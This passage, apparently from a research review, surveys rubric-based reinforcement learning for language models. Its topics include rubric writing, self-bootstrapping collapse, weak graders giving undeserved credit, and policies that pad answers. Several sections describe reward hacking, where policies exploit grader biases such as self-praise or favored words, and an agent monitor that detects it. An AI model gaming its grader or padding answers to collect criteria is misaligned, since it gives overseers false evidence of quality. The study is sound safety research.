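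Rubrics written with reference answers also did better in a test of preference accuracy, but the test probably favored them. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 answers approved by clinicians and had o3 make a worse version of each. Grader models of every size chose the better answer more often with a rubric than without one, and most often when the rubric writer had seen a reference. The references were probably the same approved answers, so the rubric writer would already have seen the better answer in each pair.

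### Letting the writer look things up

Most prompts don't come with an expert's answer. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat writing a rubric as a research task. A model searches for up to ten steps, each of which can build on earlier findings. Its task is to collect facts that a good answer needs, points on which experts disagree, and mistakes that models are likely to make, rather than to answer the prompt. It then turns these notes into separate criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets.

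Mei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts after brief training with search tools. They changed the source of the rubrics but kept the policy and method the same. The table below averages the scores on three research and search benchmarks, and on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Rubric source | Listed items per rubric | Research tasks | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
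| None (starting model) | – | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing benchmark rubrics | 8.90 | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 24.39 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | – | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy itself, round 1 | 10.49 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy itself, round 2 | 10.22 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy itself, round 3 | 10.04 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The item counts probably overstate how thorough GPT-5's rubrics are, at almost three times as many items as the benchmark's. Nearly all of GPT-5's rubrics contain grading ladders, which describe up to five levels of performance on the same point, from basic to exceptional. Mei and colleagues counted every bullet as a criterion, so one requirement with five levels could count five times. Elsewhere they give an average of 11.4 criteria for GPT-5, close to the 10.8 for Gemini and 10.3 for the policy's own rubrics.

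On the research tasks, rubrics written by GPT-5 and Gemini led to almost the same average as the benchmark rubrics. But the benchmark rubrics include two collections that GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote for Gunjal and colleagues, so this doesn't cleanly compare models with experts. The comparison also has no GPT-5 rubrics written without searching, so it can't show how much the research, the paper's central idea, added.

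The multiple-choice scores differ more, but each test used at most 400 questions. A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, what appears to be the same round-3 policy scored 55.8 in one comparison and 54.3 in another. Zhou and colleagues' results with negated rubrics suggest that multiple-choice tests may also be a poor measure of rubric quality.

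The number of criteria mattered at least as much as the source. When the policy wrote rubrics of four sizes, its average score on research tasks was 48.7 with 5 to 8 criteria, 45.4 with 15 to 25, 49.4 with 25 to 30, and 50.6 with 40 to 50. Mei and colleagues describe this as a steady improvement with size, but the score fell between the first and second sizes. The scores range over 5.2 points, twice the range across the sources in the table. On multiple choice, the shortest rubrics did best.

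### Why repeated bootstrapping didn't help steadily

The last three rows of the table come from bootstrapping, in which the policy writes the rubrics for its own next round of training. Mei and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts in each round. They hoped a better policy would write better rubrics, which would then improve it further. The policy's multiple-choice average ended about 4 points above the starting model's, which bears on whether a policy can exceed its rubric writer. But progress was uneven, with a dip in the second round.

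The rubrics seem to have caused the dip. When Mei and colleagues trained the starting model separately on each round's rubrics, the dip appeared again, so it didn't come from accumulated training. They think it occurred because the second round's criteria were too specific to teach skills that transfer to other tasks. Between the first and second rounds, the average criterion grew from 14.7 to 23.6 words, and the share of rubrics with a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% to 41.7%. But scores recovered in the third round, when 40.2% of rubrics still had thresholds, so thresholds can't be the whole explanation.

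One medical example shows that searching doesn't guarantee correct criteria. A neurologist asked about preventing another stroke in a 72-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. The first-round rubric rewarded answers that recommended overlapping warfarin with newer anticoagulants, which conflicts with standard practice. Mei and colleagues suspect that the search returned outdated or barely relevant sources and that the model lacked the knowledge to reject them. The second-round rubric removed the error and added correct dosing rules. This is one selected case, but it suggests that a rubric writer needs some knowledge to make use of more information.

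With a larger policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mei and colleagues deliberately continued for five rounds to see when the process would fail.

| Round | Average training reward | Research tasks | Rewards of 0 or at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 24.9% |
| 5 | 0.19 | Training collapsed | 76.7% |

In the fourth round, the policy earned its highest rewards while writing fluent answers that missed the topic. Because a policy that has learned to satisfy superficial criteria also writes the next set of rubrics, the problem can get worse with each round. In the fifth round, all four answers in a group became nearly identical, so their advantages vanished and learning stopped.

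The rising share of extreme rewards was a warning sign one round before the research score fell. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value, which would have ended the run at round 3. They saw a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, but two models are little evidence for a threshold.

### When the prompt is the problem

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RubricBench, argue in *QUBRIC* that even a well-informed writer may struggle if the prompt is too vague. A request such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no list of criteria can cover them all. The writer has to fall back on vague criteria, which graders apply inconsistently.

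Narrowing the prompt can create a different problem by making every criterion too hard for the policy to meet. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model rewrote this as a question about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric then required that figure, 916 ng/dL, and its source. None of the policy's four sampled answers met any of the six criteria, so the rubric provided no signal.

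Zhang and colleagues instead start with answers from four stronger models and extract the key points. A model then picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario where they are central to the answer. In the scenario for the testosterone question, a sports doctor finds a level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. The new rubric included ruling out natural causes and checking for outside sources of the hormone, and the four answers differed on 10 of its 13 criteria.

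The rubric writer then compares a stronger model's answer with the policy's and writes criteria covering what the policy left out, what the prompt explicitly requires, and some of what both answers include. This comparison shows the writer some of the policy's mistakes, which a reference answer alone can't do. That should help with pitfall criteria in particular, because the writer doesn't have to predict those mistakes. Finally, a filter keeps only prompts on which the untrained policy meets between 20% and 50% of the criteria.

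The writer also tries to include in each criterion the facts a grader needs. A grader can easily check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but has to know the science to check for "a scientifically accurate explanation". Graders agreed more often on criteria that stated the facts (average Cohen's kappa 0.72) than on those that didn't (0.61), though only 59 criteria didn't. But stating the facts also makes the result depend more on whether the writer got them right.

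Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics and graded the responses. The table gives scores on the chat benchmark ArenaHard.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompts with clearer wording only | 67.1 | 51.6 |
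| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |
| Full method without the filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| Full method, but the writer doesn't see the policy's answers | 71.1 | 53.9 |

Rubric training on the original prompts did not improve scores on this benchmark, while the full method raised both scores by several points. The gains also carried over to tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, where the full method raised the average from 56.4 to 62.7 and training on the original prompts raised it to 58.1. Those scores come from single runs. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact formatting instructions, the full method lowered the score from 84.0 to 82.3.

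The breakdown supports the argument about prompts less strongly than the overall gain does. On hard prompts, leaving out the key points lowered the score by 2.9 points, hiding the policy's answers from the writer lowered it by 5.4, and removing the filter lowered it by 6.8. Without the filter, training on the rewritten prompts scored only 1.1 points higher than training on the original ones, and lower than no training. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing prompts of suitable difficulty. For creative writing, the rewritten prompts kept most of their advantage without the filter.

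Rewriting also changes the questions the policy trains on, so it could improve the policy even if the rubrics were no better. The comparison in which the writer doesn't see the policy's answers changes only the rubrics, so it is the clearest evidence in the table that what the writer knows affects the result.

### A hundred expert judgments

Expert knowledge may be hard to find by searching, but experts can't grade every training answer. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), at the investment company Vanguard, propose collecting a few expert judgments and turning them into a reusable rubric. Their paper, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, presents financial services as the motivation, but the experiment uses Natural Questions, a collection of general questions, so it doesn't show how the method performs in finance.

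Bansal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. Bansal's team used these explanations to draw up four weighted criteria: the rewrite preserves what the user wants to know (0.35), keeps the important names and terms (0.25), is specific (0.25), and is a clean search query (0.15). A grader gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, and the training reward combines these scores with a measure of how well the search worked.

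Gunjal and colleagues used the same four general criteria for every medical and scientific question. This fixed list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. A fixed list makes more sense for search queries, since good queries have much the same qualities whatever the question.

Bansal and colleagues measured how often an answer appeared in the top three search results.

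| Method | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on a hit-or-miss reward | 68.0% |
| Trained on a graded search reward | 71.9% |
| Graded search reward plus rubric, three weightings | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 6 points over the hit-or-miss reward. But unlike the hit-or-miss run, the training runs with graded rewards could replace groups in which every answer got the same reward. It is fairer to compare the graded search reward with and without the rubric, which shows a gain of about 2 points.

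This gain is small but better supported than most differences between rubrics. The test used about 9,000 questions, and three runs with different rubric weights scored within 0.4 points of each other. The rubric also helped when training and testing used different numbers of search results. Policies that Bansal and colleagues trained on the top ten results and tested on the top three scored 69.0% without the rubric and about 73.6% with it. The rubric scores the query itself, so what a policy learns from it depends less on how many results the training reward counts.

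Bansal and colleagues didn't compare their rubric with one that a model wrote alone, so we don't know how much the experts contributed. A language model could plausibly have suggested all four criteria. Expert judgment would probably matter more in an actual financial system, where a good query may depend on regulations or a company's own terminology.

### Did anyone test the bottleneck claim?

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* claims that "rubric quality can become a bottleneck", but its main experiments don't test this. They compare rubric rewards with rewards for the final answer alone, using three sets of image-based questions and a policy with 30 billion parameters. All the rubrics come from the same process: several leading models propose criteria, and a further step merges them. Testing the claim would require changing the rubric writers, or the information they receive,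 while keeping everything else fixed.

The paper offers one observation in favor of the claim, but its reported gains don't match it. It suggests that rubrics helped less on the OpenMMR dataset because its visual puzzles came only with final answers, so the rubric writers knew little about the steps in between. Yet OpenMMR had the largest gain of the three datasets, at 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 on ViRL and 0.8 on DeepVision. The training details mention visual puzzles in DeepVision, so the explanation may have been meant for that dataset. Even then, the smaller gain could have other causes, since DeepVision also had the strongest policy to improve on, averaging 77.4 with answer-only rewards.

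## What happens to the qualities the rubric leaves out?

Most of the tests described so far, including HealthBench, score answers by rubric, so a policy could do well on them while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such losses by having strong models compare a policy's answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. The answers had improved by the rubric's standard, but judging models that weren't given the rubric usually preferred the ones from before training.

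### Telling grader errors from rubric defects

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120B) on medical questions, and the same two graders on scientific questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and the other training settings were the same. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged answers from successive stages of training. The panel's verdicts did not affect training. Two comparisons can then separate grader errors from rubric defects, because each changes only one thing.

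| Comparison | What differs | What a disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader and panel, both using the rubric | The grader | Grader error |
| Panel with the rubric and panel without it | The rubric | A defect in the rubric |

### How much of the new credit is deserved?

As training continues, the grader credits the policy with criteria that it used to miss. Some of this credit reflects progress and some is mistaken. The exploitation rate measures the mistaken part. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues find the criteria that the training grader credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier, and calculate what share of them, by weight, the panel rejects:

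$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training grader has newly credited criterion $k$, $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and the sums cover every criterion of 300 test prompts. The rate is a cautious estimate because a criterion doesn't count as a mistake if even one panel member accepts it.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
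|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel judged about two thirds of the new credit undeserved. The reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel gave them higher scores overall.

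The starting rate of 39% is a share of credits, while the earlier figure of 10.3% for medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited is a share of all verdicts, so the two can be consistent. If the answers truly met 30% of the criteria and 6.8% of all verdicts were false rejections, GPT-4o-mini would rightly credit 23.2% of all criteria and wrongly credit 10.3%. About 31% of its credits would then be wrong before the policy had learned to exploit anything.

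The rise in the exploitation rate could also just mean that real progress has slowed. Suppose that in every 25-step interval, the grader's random errors give the policy credit for 3 new criteria it doesn't meet, and the policy really learns to meet 5 others. The exploitation rate is then 3/8, or 38%. If the policy later learns to meet only 2 new criteria per interval, the rate rises to 3/5, or 60%, although the grader makes no more mistakes than before.

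Other evidence makes random error an unlikely explanation. The training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had leveled off, which random errors at fixed rates could hardly cause. In the dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the training grader's errors favored the policy. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger grader accepted, but it often gave credit wrongly. *MetaRubric* describes the same divergence in Qwen3-8B. The policy's training reward rose while a different panel of three judges gave it lower scores, whether the training grader was GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini. That policy trained on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, so expert-written rubrics don't protect against a weak grader.

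Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the panel against human experts, who had labeled about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria in each subject. On macro-F1, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and gpt-oss-120B scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. It was about five points behind on a fixed set of answers, but did far worse when a policy trained against it. A test on fixed answers can't measure how much harm a policy will do once it starts producing the kinds of answers the grader misjudges.

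The same figures make the strong grader's exploitation rate somewhat less certain. If gpt-oss-120B agrees with experts as often as the panel does, some of the 15% to 21% of new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

The strong grader removed most of the exploitation, so its runs best show the effect of the rubric itself. The panel compared the final policy's answers with those of the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 medical prompts. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges comparing overall quality without seeing the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. Both ways of judging produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model while those without it preferred the base model.

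The rubric-free judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average ratings changed from the base model to the trained one, on these prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
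| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges agreed that completeness had improved and that factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined. This fits the earlier theory that a quality the rubric omits declines when it competes with those it lists. Conciseness, which competes most directly with completeness, fell the most.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy's answers grew less on its prompts, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the others. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, but this can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them.

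A better grader also reduced the damage to qualities that the rubric didn't cover. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with only 0.95 and 0.31 with gpt-oss-120B. A weak grader seems to reward padding more, since it is more likely to give credit to an answer that touches on a topic without making the required point. But even the science policy trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the base model.

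### Were the judges biased against long answers?

The "rubric-free" judges still had instructions. Their prompt told them to rate conciseness, penalize padding and count false claims. It also told them to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. In effect, the judges had a general rubric, and a policy that writes longer answers was likely to lose points on it.

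The scale for factual correctness shows how this could happen. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four errors gets a 3. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three. The longer answer would score two points lower even though the model's error rate is the same.

The data fit this interpretation. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria requiring content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The lower rating for factual correctness may therefore mostly reflect the number of claims. The additional incorrect claims could still matter in practice, because a patient may be harmed by acting on one false claim even if the others are true.

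Yang and colleagues defend their own stronger grader by arguing that a fixed bias would shift its scores by a constant and couldn't make them fall during training. This is true if the bias affects all answers equally, but a bias against long answers lowers scores more as training makes the answers longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out errors that change with the policy.

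There are also reasons to take the rubric-free verdicts seriously. Language models usually favor long answers when they act as judges, so without the special instructions this bias would probably have helped the trained policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked the "appropriateness" of a policy's answers, which had become four times as long, and found that cutting them by 42% didn't restore their appropriateness. If the judges had merely disliked length, the shorter versions should have scored better.

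It would help to have physicians compare the two sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The human labels that Mahmoud and colleagues used cover single criteria and answers by older GPT-4 models, so they don't show which answer people would prefer overall. On HealthBench, the trained policy's score on physician-written criteria rose from 21.2 to 30.8, while its overall rating from rubric-free judges fell slightly. A physician might reasonably agree with either assessment, depending on whether a patient needs a full explanation or a short, safe recommendation.

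### Why would a rubric make answers longer and worse?

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to an imbalance in the rubrics. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Criteria that require content carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Criteria against faults, such as incorrect claims or fabricated details, carried only 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group. In HealthBench, content criteria carried 76.1% of the weight and criteria against faults carried 22.5%.

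Some imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading, irrelevant or false. RubricHub's design may have added to the imbalance, since Li and colleagues left out negative criteria after finding that they lowered the HealthBench score. A test that also gives most of its points to content might not have shown what the policy lost.

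Under such a rubric, adding text can raise the score but rarely lowers it. If a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria, a paragraph that meets one more of them raises the reward by almost 4 percentage points. If the paragraph also repeats an earlier point, drifts from the question or includes a false claim, those faults don't lower the reward unless a criterion covers them. GRPO would then favor the answer with that paragraph over an otherwise identical answer without it.

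The trained policy behaved as this explanation predicts. By weight, the share of content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges' rating for safety didn't improve, so the policy may have learned to add standard warnings without giving safer advice.

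This evidence is correlational. Hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt only with itself at different stages of training. Within prompts, meeting more content criteria went with longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), while satisfying fault criteria had no relation to length. But almost any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. If the policy grew wordier for some other reason, the longer answers would also happen to meet more content criteria. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of the reward and training again, which they leave to future work. They also trained only one policy per setting.

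Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Eat Your Precision*. They describe the usual rubric reward as a measure of recall, meaning how much of the desired content an answer includes. They add a reward for precision, which requires each part of the answer to be necessary and factually correct. With the usual reward, the trained policy won 10.6% of comparisons with its base model on RubricHub's medical prompts. With the precision reward added, it won 68.0%, and its win rate on HealthBench rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Its answers were shorter but met about as many criteria, so good coverage had not required the extra length.

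This is much stronger evidence that the reward caused the decline. It doesn't show how much of the decline came from unnecessary content and how much from false claims, because the new reward penalizes both.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that missing criteria are only part of the problem. It kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined them. Crediting a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the grader give one overall mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. When each criterion earns its own points, a policy can collect them one at a time by adding loosely connected material. This is harder when several criteria must be met together. An overall mark can also reflect faults that no criterion mentions.

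The paper also tested other explanations. A judge from a different model family ranked the policies in the same order. Fine-tuning on the same rubric data without reinforcement learning produced a policy that scored above the untrained model, so the data alone didn't cause the decline. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model restored appropriateness only once the policy had stopped learning. More than half of the loss remained even with the better ways of combining criteria, so omissions from the rubric could still explain much of it.

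### Warning signs during training

A developer usually can't afford to have three frontier models check every criterion throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy itself. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

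$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If $\ell$ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy already tends to write the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric.

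This makes sense as a target because the policy does much better when it sees the criteria. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical rubrics when they were in its prompt and 0.25 when they weren't. Training with the weak grader never raised its score without the rubrics above 0.38. Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.25 is trivial, since a criterion that requires a specific fact also reveals that fact. Still, the 0.75 score means that the base model's writing ability didn't keep the trained policy from exceeding 0.38.

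Within each run, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing or widened again in the middle of training, although the training reward did not indicate that training should stop. With the strong graders, the gap kept closing until the end. In medical runs with the weak grader and policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best possible stopping point. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have given a panel reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below it.

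However, the gap can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it measures how close the policy comes to answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving while rubric-free judges increasingly favored the base model, so a developer relying on the gap would have seen no reason to stop training.

Another approach is to look for suspicious changes in the answers themselves. Testing this requires training runs in which the time and cause of the problem are known, such as the runs with planted grader biases mentioned earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe those runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. One judge scored each answer by the rubric, and a second added a bonus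 of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The four features were favored words, kindly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure. The researchers tried each feature on both sets of prompts, for a total of eight runs. Because the two scores were separate, they could see when the policy began to gain the bonus at the expense of the task.

The table shows the six runs in which this happened. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

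| Training prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kindly phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy was quickest to exploit features that already tended to appear in good answers, since training reinforced both together. Quality D spread the same way in the four-answer example, because it happened to accompany B. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues made the bonus smaller or larger. Once exploitation began, it spread quickly for every feature except the three-part structure, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even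 when asked directly.

The damage depended on which feature earned a bonus. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 44.4 with a bonus for favored words, but only 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, which is lower than before training. Scores on general benchmarks sometimes barely changed, perhaps because their judges also reward these features.

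Wang and colleagues then built an agent to detect exploitation from the training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, measures how common the shortcut is and narrows down when it began. The best version found the problem in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined a few answers at fixed intervals missed the problem in three of the six runs, even when it was given the scores.

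Comparing early and late answers doesn't depend on the rubric, so it might also detect that answers are becoming longer or less relevant. Wang and colleagues tested it only on planted features that their second judge rewarded. Their test also included only runs with a real problem, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### A run in which answers got shorter

Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Autorubric*) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers against criteria written by experts, about 7 per prompt. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer length fell by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

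These figures probably overstate the change. Rao and Callison-Burch measured the policy at ten points in training and reported the highest-scoring one, using the same 81 prompts to choose it and to measure the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was only 0.023 and could easily have been due to chance. Answer length went up and down over the whole run without a clear trend, so the policy may not have been learning to write shorter answers. Still, there was no sign of the steady growth that Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

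The difference is plausibly due to the type of task. Most of the gain came from criteria about style, phrasing and format, which unnecessary text can easily violate. But in medical rubrics, extra text is often the easiest way to meet another criterion. A list of 7 criteria also gives a model fewer chances to earn points by adding material than a list of 26.

The experts may have helped by writing more balanced criteria, but the comparison can't show this because the prompts, policy, grader and grading method also differed. Rao and Callison-Burch had the grader check each criterion separately, while Mahmoud and colleagues had it check the whole list at once, which may make it easier for a policy to get undeserved credit.

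The reported policy had also trained for only 25 steps, compared with more than 450 in the medical runs. This may explain why no serious exploitation appeared. It probably doesn't explain why the answers became shorter, because the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong grader was already writing answers about 9% longer on HealthBench after 25 steps.

Besides measuring rubric scores, Rao and Callison-Burch tested the policy on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows exact instructions, not whether it is accurate or relevant. The policy's scores rose slightly or stayed level on eight of nine types of instruction, but this result was not statistically significant. The shorter answers may also have been more accurate or relevant, or they may have been shorter because the policy left out useful material that none of the 7 criteria required.

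## Can repairing a rubric before training raise the limit?

If a policy tends to get worse at whatever its rubric leaves out, one remedy is to find and close the gaps before training. *Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), does this by attacking each rubric with deliberately bad answers and revising it whenever an attack succeeds. (A different group developed rubric dropout.) The repaired rubrics rank answers more accurately than the originals and train better policies, but the training gains are mostly smaller and less consistent than the ranking gains.

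### How RubricArmor repairs a rubric

The method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone. All criteria count equally, so the reward is simply the share that an answer meets. Each round of repair then has five steps:

1. An attacker model reads the prompt and the rubric, writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
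2. The grader checks the answer against each criterion. The attack goes ahead only if the answer earns full reward.
3. A quality judge decides whether the defect is really there and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. If the judge confirms the defect, a repairer revises the rubric to catch it.
5. The grader scores the bad answer again. The revision stands only if the answer now loses reward and a reviewer agrees that the new criteria catch the defect and preserve the valid old ones.

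The attacker and the repairer can consult a record of earlier attacks and repairs. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital and gives the answer full marks, while the repaired one also checks the location. In the earlier example with criteria A, B, C and D, the attacker could use the answer ABC to expose a rubric that omits D. The attack can also expose a rubric that inverts D, because an answer then has to fail D to earn full marks.

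Some defects would survive this process. One model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so the process can't correct that model's own factual errors. If the model had learned the wrong dose of bicarbonate, it would find no defect in an answer that recommended it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. The grader also never checks that a good answer keeps its reward after a revision. If the repairer added a needless requirement that the bad answer happened to fail, only the reviewer could stop it. Because an attack has to earn full marks, a bad answer that meets four of five criteria never triggers a repair, even though a policy could still increase its reward by writing it.

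### Why the attacker has to write an answer

Yang and colleagues measured how the repairs affected preference accuracy, which is how often a rubric scores the better of two answers higher. They used nine test sets covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the method.

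| Version | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 70.11% |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| The attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, without trying to make it bad | 72.80% |
| Full method | 77.09% |

In the version without answers, a model essentially criticizes its own rubric, and this gained only 1.6 points. On Chat-Hard, where the worse answer departs subtly from the instructions, it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairing unconfirmed defects can make a rubric penalize valid answers. The version without the adversarial aim also skipped the quality judge, so its result doesn't isolate the aim's contribution.

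The repairs must have produced the gain mostly by changing what the criteria said, not by adding more of them. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks that supplied the test sets, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

Which model writes the rubric could matter more than whether the rubric is repaired. Unrepaired rubrics from GLM-5.1 reached 85.40% on JudgeBench, while repaired rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite reached 73.63%. The gap may be larger on JudgeBench than on other tasks, because each of its pairs has an objectively correct answer, and a model that can solve the problem can put the solution into the rubric. Repair raised GLM-5.1's score by less than a point, to 86.29%, perhaps because its rubrics had few mistakes left that the same model could recognize.

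### Do rubrics with higher preference accuracy train better policies?

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They compared five sources of rubrics: the unrepaired rubrics, their own rubrics, and those from TICK, RocketEval and Chasing the Tail. TICK and RocketEval turn the prompt into a checklist in one pass, while Chasing the Tail refines a rubric by comparing strong answers.

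The table shows each method's preference accuracy alongside the benchmark results for two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the stronger Qwen3-4B. BiGGen-Bench scores answers against criteria written for each prompt. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a policy's answer beats a fixed model's answer. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard figures are corrected for style.

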